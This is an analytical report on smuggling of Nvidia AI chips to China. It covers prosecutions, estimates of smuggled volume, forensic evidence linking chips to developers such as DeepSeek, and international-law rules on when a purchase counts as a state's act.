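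Sun has pleaded guilty, admitting to the conspiracy in court, so the evidence for a diversion scheme is no longer limited to untested allegations. His plea does not settle the case against Liaw, because US courts generally do not let prosecutors use one defendant's guilty plea as proof that another is guilty. Sun would have to testify, and Liaw's lawyers could then ask what he hoped to gain by it. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Sun pleaded under an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether he will cooperate. The court expects to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

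No court has yet tested the allegations against Liaw, who maintains his innocence, or Chang, who remains a fugitive. The judge has moved Liaw's trial from 2 November 2026 to March 2027 because Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena. Liaw's lawyer told the court in June that the company's response might produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

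Super Micro says that it was a victim. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by two independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, points out that the company gave little detail. The finding is also limited to current managers, and Liaw was a senior manager until the day the charges became public. The directors also found no evidence of sales to banned companies or individuals, but this does little to rebut the prosecution's theory that Company-1 was a permitted buyer that hid forbidden ones.

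An earlier internal investigation at Super Micro gives another reason for caution. Completed in 2024, it examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get round export controls or knew of any diversion. If prosecutors are right about the dates, the smuggling was under way at the time. The later investigation's findings deserve more weight because it reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who had bought restricted products. Still, investigators who look at a company's own files can easily miss a scheme whose participants used encrypted messages and false records.

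The criminal inquiry has also widened. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, seeking information on matters including diverted Super Micro products, according to a Reuters report of 2 December 2026 carried by The Jerusalem Post, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. Nvidia's sales and warranty records might help trace individual chips, though neither the company nor the Justice Department has said what the subpoenas cover. Manhattan prosecutors are separately examining whether entities linked to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, helped smuggle Super Micro products, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*. Super Micro says Megaspeed was never its customer, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

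### Who used the Super Micro servers?

According to the public account of the charges, the servers went to unnamed purchasers in China. Tom's Hardware relays reports that a Thai company received them and that they then went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving the restricted hardware. Those reports may be right, but prosecutors have not included these claims in the charges, and Sun is not known to have admitted them.

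Prosecutors may know who the users were even though the indictment does not name them. They usually avoid naming companies they have not charged, which is why the indictment describes even Super Micro without naming it. They also do not need to identify the users to win a conviction, because the offence is exporting the servers to China without a licence.

If the allegations are true, Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker, knew about the diversion. But the case contains little evidence about who used the chips. It would establish only the first step in attributing their use to a Chinese AI developer, and more evidence about Liaw could not establish the remaining steps.

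### How the other prosecutions compare

Operation Gatekeeper is a smaller case, but it is further along. Prosecutors said in December 2025 that Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, which he had bought from a supplier in North Carolina. His offences ran from October 2024 to May 2025. The $160 million includes chips that never reached China. Officials seized some and said they had stopped about $100 million more from leaving. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having arrived. At roughly $34,000 each, they would be worth about $60 million, which is consistent with the amount remaining.

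The evidence in the Houston case also does not identify who used the chips. The US Attorney said such chips could help design weapons and operate drones, but KEDT notes that prosecutors did not speculate about what anyone was doing with these chips or whether a foreign government was involved.

Even when a smuggling case is well documented, defence lawyers can use a later licensing policy to question how dangerous the exports were, though the policy does not make earlier unlicensed exports lawful. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) describes a Houston chip-smuggling case in which the judge required prosecutors to produce private White House communications about President Trump's decision to let vetted Chinese customers buy advanced chips. The judge reversed himself in June 2026.

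The other cases are mainly useful for their scale. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with exporting chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that, according to prosecutors, had never handled a property sale. The case involved 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China. Tom's Hardware reported that in autumn 2026, shortly before Sun's plea, authorities in California arrested a technology company's chief executive over an alleged $300 million of Nvidia servers. An arrest alone is the weakest outcome in the table below.

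| Case | Value or quantity | Main evidence made public | Outcome | Highest link of the chain reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Orders beyond capacity, false leases, dummy servers, camera footage, messages | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty and awaits trial; Chang a fugitive | Diversion, admitted by Sun and disputed by Liaw |
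| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | $160 million, much of it stopped | False cargo descriptions, $50 million in wire transfers | Hsu pleaded guilty | Diversion, admitted |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | 400 A100 chips | Front company, wire transfers | Charges against four people | Diversion, alleged |
| California arrest, autumn 2026 | $300 million | None reported in detail | Arrest | Diversion, alleged |

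None of these cases has publicly established the second link, a named developer that received or used the chips. This is partly because American investigators can reach brokers more easily than they can reach Chinese data centres, and partly because the smugglers they catch have usually sold the chips to someone else. According to Epoch AI, every diversion case known so far went through middlemen.

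### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Prosecutions reveal only the smuggling that someone noticed. Epoch AI tried to estimate the rest and concluded with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate covers only chips physically moved into China, not remote access to chips elsewhere.

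It starts with a list of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The H100-equivalent total is higher because many of the chips are Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s. A100s are older and count as less than one H100 each, so Janford's 400 A100s add only 126 H100-equivalents.

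Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000) account for 89 per cent of the list's total. The Super Micro figure is based on the assumption that all $2.5 billion of sales were diverted, and the Megaspeed figure comes from the gap between the chips the company imported and those Nvidia counted at its sites. Epoch AI recognises that both may be too high, so its model includes the possibility that only half of the Super Micro servers, and none of Megaspeed's chips, reached China. It then discounts the remainder for inaccurate reporting, keeping about 80 per cent in the median case.

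The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

total smuggled = (alleged diversions × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the listed cases arrived. If investigators and journalists have detected 80 per cent of all smuggling, the smuggled total is 187,500. If they have detected 25 per cent, it is 600,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Its median estimate is about 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

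The detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. It uses a median of about 25 per cent, influenced by estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note gives 10 to 60. Epoch AI reasonably argues that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The comparison with tax evasion is less convincing, because tax authorities can look for anomalies in the returns that almost everybody files, and there are no such returns for smuggling.

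Applying one detection rate to every case is also a problem because the cases differ so much in size. Epoch AI's list includes a company that bought $2.5 billion of servers and a college student whose case involved six chips, and the company was surely easier to notice. If investigators have already found most of the largest schemes, dividing their volume by 0.25 overstates the total, because it assumes three undetected cases as large as the Super Micro one for each such case found. But prosecutors may be keeping other large cases secret. Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments to Company-1 on hold long before the public knew about the case.

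### Counting from the Chinese side

A separate calculation multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a vendor. Epoch AI puts the number of vendors in 2024 at between 38 and 150, and annual sales at 204 to 12,000 chips each. It assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through vendors. With 75 vendors selling 2,000 chips each, for example, the total would be 150,000, or about 183,000 after the allowance.

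Journalists supplied most of these figures. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Advertisements are easy to place, and several vendors may be offering the same consignment, so counting shops could inflate the total. The evidence of volume is better for 2025. The Financial Times reported sales of over $1 billion between April and July of that year, during a temporary American ban on the H20.

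The vendor method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages this with the diversion estimate, which it weights more heavily, and gets a median of 660,000 and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is still closer to the vendor figure because averaging two distributions with long upper tails pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the range, which would be fully justified only if the two methods' errors were independent. Both methods use some of the same cases and newspaper reports, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the combined range.

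Earlier estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that around 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI notes that its median falls well within their ranges, and their medians within its own. This agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would give, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from CNAS. An error in the CNAS assumptions would therefore affect all three.

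I would be surprised if the total smuggled were tiny, given the guilty pleas already entered and the open market for these chips in China. The evidence is consistent with smuggling being either a useful supplement to China's lawful supply or the country's largest single source of AI chips.

### Why a national total cannot identify a user

None of these calculations identifies the companies that ended up with the chips. The diversion method counts chips that left the lawful supply chain, and the vendor method counts chips that sellers offered.

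If a third of China's computing power came from smuggled chips, the chance that a particular developer used them would depend on how the chips were spread among developers. Suppose thirty developers had equal amounts of computing power. If ten used only smuggled chips and the rest used none, the chance for a developer picked at random would be one in three. If smuggled chips supplied a third of every developer's computing power, it would be 100 per cent. Real developers also differ in size, wealth and access to lawful chips, so the chance may vary from one to another.

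Many of the buyers may not be AI developers. One broker on Epoch AI's list was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so a buyer there can purchase smuggled hardware openly from a shop, perhaps after several resales, without dealing with the person who broke American law.

A national total can still help an investigator judge whether a claim is plausible. If Lantern, the invented developer from the earlier example, claimed that nobody in China could have obtained 800 H100s in 2025, the estimates would be good evidence against it, because 800 chips are only about 0.12 per cent of the median total. But because that share is so small, the estimates cannot show that Lantern had the chips, and they do not directly support the allegations against a real company such as DeepSeek. An investigator needs evidence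 that connects the chips to the specific company.

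## What evidence ties chips or training compute to a particular AI developer?

Much of the public argument over which developers use restricted chips concerns DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose cheap, capable models shook stock markets in early 2025. American officials and journalists have repeatedly accused it of using such chips but have not published documents that outsiders can check. DeepSeek publishes technical papers and its models' weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers can search these for traces of the hardware, and in November 2026 one researcher reported finding some.

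### What officials and journalists have alleged

The early claims were about H100s, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell freely in China. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, alleged that DeepSeek had 50,000 of them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies* reports that later that year an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s. The official said that DeepSeek had tried to get around the controls through shell companies in South-East Asia and had sought remote access to American chips in data centres there, but would not say whether it had succeeded. Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number.

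Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". The Tom's Hardware article includes no reply from DeepSeek or the Chinese government. Nvidia can search its own sales records, but those would list a shell company's purchase under the shell company's name, so its reply is good evidence of what DeepSeek bought openly but weak evidence of whether it got chips in other ways.

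In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a new model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Bloomberg Law's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), says that workers installed the chips in data centres in countries that permitted their sale, companies that develop server equipment inspected the installations, and workers then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. The Information put the number at about 2,000 chips, but it cited unnamed sources and did not identify the countries. According to *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek* (Alleyne, 2025), Nvidia called the claim unsubstantiated and "far-fetched" but promised to investigate any credible tip. The article includes no response from DeepSeek or Beijing.

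"Far-fetched" looks too strong after the Super Micro indictment, where prosecutors allege that people went to similar trouble to deceive inspectors. But the method being plausible doesn't show that DeepSeek was the customer.

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were probably clustered in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the American chips before releasing the model. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official would not say how the government knew about the chips or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. The Chinese embassy objected to "overstretching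 the concept of national security" and to politicising trade and technology, but neither admitted nor denied anything about the chips.

These accounts may not be independent, because the unnamed people could have relied on one another or on the same intelligence, and readers have no way to tell. The accounts also concern different chips, so proof that DeepSeek trained its 2026 model on Blackwells would not show that it held H100s in 2025. The February statement is the most useful because it specifies a chip generation, a region and a purpose, and someone with access to electricity records or to the building could confirm or refute it.

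### What has happened since

DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, in two versions, Flash and Pro. It had named the H800 as the chip used to train V3, its December 2024 model, but much less is on record about the chips used for V4. Many reports said that DeepSeek was training on Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, Hugging Face's survey of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in early May 2026, found that DeepSeek had not disclosed any Ascend training in its model descriptions or technical reports. DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since the survey found that many developers disclose little.

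On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, made a more specific accusation against a different developer, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. He alleged that it had acquired servers containing GB300s, a Blackwell product, and had used GB300s in Thailand. He thought Moonshot had probably trained its models on them.

Eastland and Diaz reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November, along with a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba and five other South-East Asian entities. DeepSeek was not among them. The department cited a significant risk of diversion to unauthorised users. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips.

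### Papers and code: the Tencent study

The simplest evidence of a developer's hardware is its own statement. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) collected such statements by Tencent, the Chinese games and internet company, and then tested how much Tencent's code would have revealed without them. It found that Tencent had named the H20 as the chip behind its language model Hunyuan-Large and the A100 as the one behind an image model. A team that had earlier worked under Tencent's name mentioned eight H100s in a paper on generating video games.

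The code test worked by elimination. Tencent's training scripts used a communications library that runs only on Nvidia chips, which ruled out AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. They also used a 16-bit number format that Nvidia first supported in its Ampere generation, which includes the A100, so older chips were ruled out. The Hunyuan-Large script let chips on different machines read each other's memory directly. Nvidia allows this only on data-centre products, which ruled out gaming cards. That left a handful of data-centre chips, including the A100, the H100 and the H20, and the code did not show which of them Tencent had used.

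Gupta and colleagues also found evidence suggesting that Tencent was using its own machines. Tencent had tuned network settings that cloud customers can rarely change, and none of the large American and Chinese cloud companies they checked was renting out H20s.

The study was presented as the first concrete public evidence of how leading Chinese laboratories evade the controls, but its findings are weaker evidence of evasion than that suggests. Nvidia sold A100s lawfully in China before October 2022, and the study lists stockpiling as one way to get chips. Eight H100s fit in one server, which a research team could have rented. The H20 was legal to export at the time.

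The Institute for Progress nevertheless argued in 2025 that Tencent's H20s probably did breach the rules, because a separate provision bars exports of many chips to China for use in a "supercomputer" above a set size. It calculated that a cluster below the limit would have needed at least four months to train Hunyuan-Large. The argument is reasonable, but Tencent had not disclosed how long training took. Although everyone agreed about the chip, the case for a breach therefore depended on the cluster's likely size.

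Developers can easily remove this kind of trace. They can leave the hardware out of the paper or take down a project's website, although archived copies may survive, as they did for one Tencent project. They can also delete the revealing settings from a script, or publish one written for different machines. Even a genuine script shows what somebody prepared to run, which may differ from what the company ran.

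### Number formats and electricity

Numbers stored with fewer bits, or binary digits, are less precise but faster for chips to process. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H800, has circuits for 8-bit arithmetic, and Blackwell added circuits for a 4-bit format called FP4. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek released V4 in a mixture of FP4 and 8-bit numbers, which suggests but does not prove that DeepSeek trained it on Blackwells.

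An FP4 release is not enough to conclude that the developer used Blackwells. A developer can train a model with longer numbers on any chip and round them afterwards. It might choose FP4 because customers with Blackwells will run the model faster, or because a smaller file takes up less memory. The format is also easy to change. SemiAnalysis tested V4 on the older H200 using a different version of the weights from the one DeepSeek released. A developer that wanted to hide its Blackwells could release 8-bit weights.

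Electricity use is better evidence of a cluster's size than of which chips it contains. An H800 draws up to about 700 watts, so the 2,048 that DeepSeek said it used for V3 would draw up to about 1.4 megawatts, before cooling. About 1,430 B200s, at 1,000 watts each, would draw the same. An investigator with the meter readings could confirm that somebody in the building was running a large computing job for weeks, but could not identify the chips or the customer. A small cluster would also be hard to pick out in a data centre that uses fifty megawatts, and the operator could disguise the pattern by running other work at the same time.

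### The fingerprint in the weights

The strongest technical evidence so far comes from the starting values of a model's weights. Before training, software fills the weights with random-looking numbers, which a generator produces from a single number called the seed. The same seed and settings always give the same numbers. A GPU splits this work among many threads that run in parallel, and the number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has.

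Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, compares the threads to people writing numbers in a long row of boxes. With 48 writers, the first fills boxes 1, 49 and 97, but with 40, the first fills boxes 1, 41 and 81. Each writer has the same list of numbers in both cases, but the numbers end up in different boxes. The number of threads depends on the chip. An H100, H200 or H800 uses 270,336, a B200 or B300 uses 303,104, and a GB200 or GB300 uses 311,296.

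Training changes most of the starting values, but weights reserved for symbols that never appear in the training data stay almost exactly as they were. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for those that best reproduced these surviving values. He then tested the best combinations on weights he had kept out of the search. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, reports that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, including both versions of V4, matched Blackwell. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper.

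Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that DePue ran the standard software on a real B300 and exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights. A Hopper chip reproduced the surviving rows of V3 but not those of V4-Flash. AMD's MI300X can reproduce the Blackwell layouts with about half of its processing units switched off, so DePue also checked 377 values on which AMD and Nvidia chips would differ. V4-Flash matched Nvidia on 363 of them and AMD on none. He could not rule out AMD this way for the other five models, though he considers it very unlikely that they were trained on AMD chips.

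The matches are unlikely to be coincidental. DePue expected the best chance match in such a large search to reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations above ordinary random variation), and the best result for each of the six models was at least 49 sigma. But sigma measures only how unlikely a chance match is, so a high value does not rule out a mistaken assumption or deliberate deception.

The method's results also matched the developer's public statement for all 24 models whose hardware is known. This is good support, although with only 24 models the error rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Those developers had also disclosed their hardware, so they had no reason to disguise it.

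The fingerprint shows where software created the starting weights, but a developer could then move them to other chips for training. DePue accepts that Blackwell training is only an inference, though it is a fairly strong one, since a company with a large Blackwell cluster would naturally use it for the expensive part of the work. The inference could also fit the reports about Ascend chips if DeepSeek used both. His estimate that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells is close to The Information's figure of 2,000, but the agreement is weak evidence because his full range runs from 750 to 6,000 and he says he is not confident in these estimates.

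A developer could defeat the method by creating the starting weights on an ordinary processor, or by overwriting the unused rows before release. Creating the starting weights on an H800 and then training on Blackwells would leave a false Hopper fingerprint. DePue found no recognisable trace in DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed it, as the official predicted in February, or just changed its software. Because developers now know what to hide, a Hopper match in a model released after November 2026 will be less reassuring than one in an older model.

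In the sources it reviewed, The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* found no comment from any of the companies.

### A compute check on DeepSeek-V3

The fingerprint cannot settle the older dispute about H100s, because the H100 and H800 use the same number of threads. Arithmetic on DeepSeek's published figures provides another test. Its V3 paper reports that the model has about 37 billion active parameters (the weights used for any one piece of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 2.79 million H800 chip-hours.

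Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. The model needs two of these, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. So the total is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so 2.79 million chip-hours are about 10 billion chip-seconds. Dividing gives the average speed of each chip:

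3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.0 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 330 trillion operations per second

The table compares this with the maximum speeds that Nvidia advertises for dense arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 16-bit maximum | 8-bit maximum | Could it average 330? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | No 8-bit floating-point mode | No |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | No |
| H800 | About 990 | About 1,980 | Yes |
| H100 | About 990 | About 1,980 | Yes |

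An average of 330 is a third of the H800's 16-bit maximum and a sixth of its 8-bit maximum. This speed is believable because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Unemployment Labs assumes 35 per cent of the maximum in its own estimates. The hours also fit the stated size of the cluster, since 2,048 chips would run that many hours in about 57 days.

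The check could have exposed a careless lie. If DeepSeek had claimed only 500,000 chip-hours, each chip would have needed to average about 1,800 trillion operations per second, an implausibly high rate that is over nine-tenths of the chip's 8-bit maximum.

But the H100 does arithmetic as fast as the H800, and an efficient program can partly compensate for the H800's slower links. The calculation would therefore look the same if DeepSeek had trained V3 on H100s and changed the name of the chip in the paper. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters from the published weights, but they can't check the tokens and hours that DeepSeek reported. The figures also cover only one training run, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H800s while using H100s for experiments or for serving customers.

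The check therefore makes DeepSeek's account plausible. It does not contradict Reuters' sources, who alleged that DeepSeek had H100s, because DeepSeek could have had them without training V3 on them.

### Taking products apart: Huawei and TSMC

Physical evidence was much more useful in the case of Huawei. Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from making them for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dismantles electronics to study them, opened one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found that TSMC had made the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and Huawei said that TSMC had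 made no chips for it since the 2020 rules took effect.

The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei bought more than two million dies through shell companies, and reported in 2025 that TSMC faced a possible $1 billion fine.

This evidence was strong because a die is made to a particular customer's design, so TSMC could look up who had ordered it. TechInsights had found the die inside a product with Huawei's name on it. These facts connect the front customer's order to Huawei even without leaked messages. It is hard to see how Huawei could have put the dies in its own processors without anyone there knowing their source, though this does not show who approved the purchase.

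Nvidia, by contrast, sells identical chips to thousands of customers, and nobody can take a language model apart to find the chips that trained it. The nearest equivalent for DeepSeek would be a server from its data centre with a serial number that Nvidia or the server maker could trace. No such server has appeared in public.

### Innocent explanations

Even good evidence that a developer used a controlled chip leaves several lawful explanations to exclude.

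Chips bought lawfully before they were banned can explain much of the hardware that Chinese developers have disclosed. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia's H800 was on sale in China for nearly seven months before the ban. DeepSeek could therefore have bought its 2,048 chips without deception, although the institute thinks the V3 cluster probably breached the supercomputer rule. Because some Hopper chips were sold lawfully, a Hopper fingerprint in a model's weights is nearly useless as evidence of smuggling. If Lantern, the invented developer, had published its model's weights, they would be equally consistent with the smuggled H100s in Inner Mongolia and the lawful H800s that Lantern thought it was renting. Earlier lawful sales can't explain Blackwells, because Nvidia has never been free to sell them in China.

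A licence is the easiest explanation for the US government to check, because BIS knows which licences it has issued. Outsiders depend on announcements and leaks. Unemployment Labs found no report of a licence to export any of the relevant Blackwells to China. H200s are harder to judge because licensed sales have been possible since January 2026.

The most serious alternative explanation for V4 is that DeepSeek trained it on compute rented abroad. DeepSeek released the model seven months before the remote-access rule took effect, when most lawyers treated such rentals as lawful. Other Chinese companies were using chips this way on a large scale. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* quotes a letter in which Senator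 Maria Cantwell cited reports that ByteDance and Alibaba had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

DePue's fingerprint would look the same whether DeepSeek's Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia or Malaysia, so it isn't evidence for either location. The claim that they are in China comes from The Information's unnamed sources and from the official, who would not say how the government knew. Rental contracts, payments, the foreign data centre's logs or travel records could settle the question. Travel records could help because Chinese engineers have reportedly flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on rented servers. Investigators would also need to check who owned the chips, because BIS would say that the seller needed a licence if DeepSeek bought them through a foreign subsidiary.

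Distillation, which means training a new model on an older one's answers, can let a developer reach a given standard with less computing power. This weakens the argument, sometimes made, that a model is so good that its developer must have had more chips than it admits. The official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwells also said that its model probably relied on distillation from American models. If so, V4's quality is a poorer guide to the number of chips used to develop it.

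Distillation can't explain the fingerprint, because copying a model's answers does not copy its weights. But a developer that started from another company's published weights could inherit a Blackwell fingerprint without ever using a Blackwell chip. This seems unlikely for V4-Flash, which shares a seed with DeepSeek's own V3, though the shared seed would be weaker evidence if it were a common default. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro also has the same seed as the company's earlier K3 and may simply be K3 with further training, so it is weak evidence of which chips Moonshot used later.

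### Proposals for a forensic laboratory

The public case about V4's hardware depends heavily on one self-published study. DePue offers his scripts and test data to reviewers on request, but no public body is responsible for checking them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Could a National AI Forensics Lab Help Address AI Chip Smuggling?* (2022) proposed a network of laboratories to do this kind of work, modelled on the scientists who learned to trace smuggled nuclear material after thefts from the former Soviet Union in the 1990s. It recommended research on fingerprinting chips and models and on detecting large training runs from a distance, with police and prosecutors advising on how to collect the evidence.

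The idea was vague when the foundation published it, a few weeks after the first chip controls, but it is more practical now that there is a method to test. A laboratory could train small models on known chips, have some staff try to hide which chips were used, and measure how often others identify them correctly. That error rate would be more useful in court than agreement with 24 developers who had nothing to hide. Staff could also save dated copies of models, papers and code before anyone edits them.

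Nuclear forensics can use physical signs in uranium of how it was made. That advantage would be hard to reproduce for AI, because a developer can rewrite every weight in a model before publishing it. A forensic laboratory would also have nothing to examine if a developer stopped releasing weights, and an aggressive programme of public accusations might encourage some developers to stop.

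## When is an illicit acquisition the act of a state?

In March 2026, Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* mentioned an incident in which "China smuggled in Blackwell chips". "China" could mean the army, a state-owned company, a private developer or a gang of smugglers. The difference matters because international law doesn't normally attribute a private company's conduct to the state. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles aren't a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything.

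### Five relations between a state and a purchase

| Relation | Article | Is the purchase the state's act? |
|---|---|---|
| An organ of the state buys the chips | 4 | Yes, if its officials act in an official capacity |
| A state-owned firm buys them | 5 or 8 | Usually not |
| A private firm buys them on state instructions | 8 | Yes, if the instructions cover the purchase |
| The state knows about the purchase and tolerates it | None | No, though the state may have to answer for its own inaction |
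| The state later benefits | 11 | No, unless it adopts the purchase as its own |

Article 4 covers every organ of the state, whatever its rank, including the army, ministries, courts and local governments. After the Second World War, a Franco-Italian commission held Italy responsible for a decree issued by the region of Sicily. Under Article 7, an official's act counts as the state's even if it exceeds his authority or breaks his orders. In the Lantern example, an untested source reported that a deputy mayor had arranged the purchase of the smuggled servers. If he did so as deputy mayor, his part was an act of China, even if nobody in Beijing knew. It would be a private act only if it had no real connection with his office, and a corrupt motive wouldn't be enough.

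International law treats a company as separate from its owner, even when the owner is a state. Article 5 attributes a firm's conduct to the state only when the law gives the firm some governmental power and the firm is using it. The commission's commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for the company's policing, but not for its ticket sales or train purchases. A state-owned telecoms company's purchase of servers is much closer to the purchase of trains. It could still be the state's act under Article 8 if officials used their control of the company to bring it about. The city's one-third stake in Lantern's data centre doesn't show that officials used control in this way.

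Article 8 also covers private firms that act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct in question. If a ministry told Lantern to buy 800 H100s through Harbour, the purchase would be China's act. If the ministry told Lantern to double its computing power by the end of the year, and Lantern chose to use a smuggler, the purchase probably would not be China's act. A state that gives a private company a lawful task generally isn't responsible if the company carries it out unlawfully.

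The 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran illustrates the last two relations. For the initial attack, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Iran responsible only for failing to protect the embassy, as diplomatic law required. The militants' conduct became Iran's when Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and the authorities decided to continue it. Article 11 requires this kind of adoption, and general approval is not enough. A Chinese minister's praise for a model trained on smuggled chips wouldn't make the smuggling China's act. If the army later rented the same chips, its use of them would be an act of the state, but the original purchase would still be the developer's.

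### Effective control and overall control

Most of the legal argument is about how much control Article 8 requires. In 1986 the ICJ decided Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. To attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, Nicaragua had to prove that Washington had "effective control" of the particular operations in which they were committed, and the contras' heavy dependence on American money was not enough to prove that.

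In 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in its appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. It asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces, which required that it had helped plan and supervise their military operations as well as paying for and equipping them. The tribunal did not require proof that Yugoslavia had ordered each act. But it applied the test only to organised groups, and still required specific instructions for a private individual acting alone.

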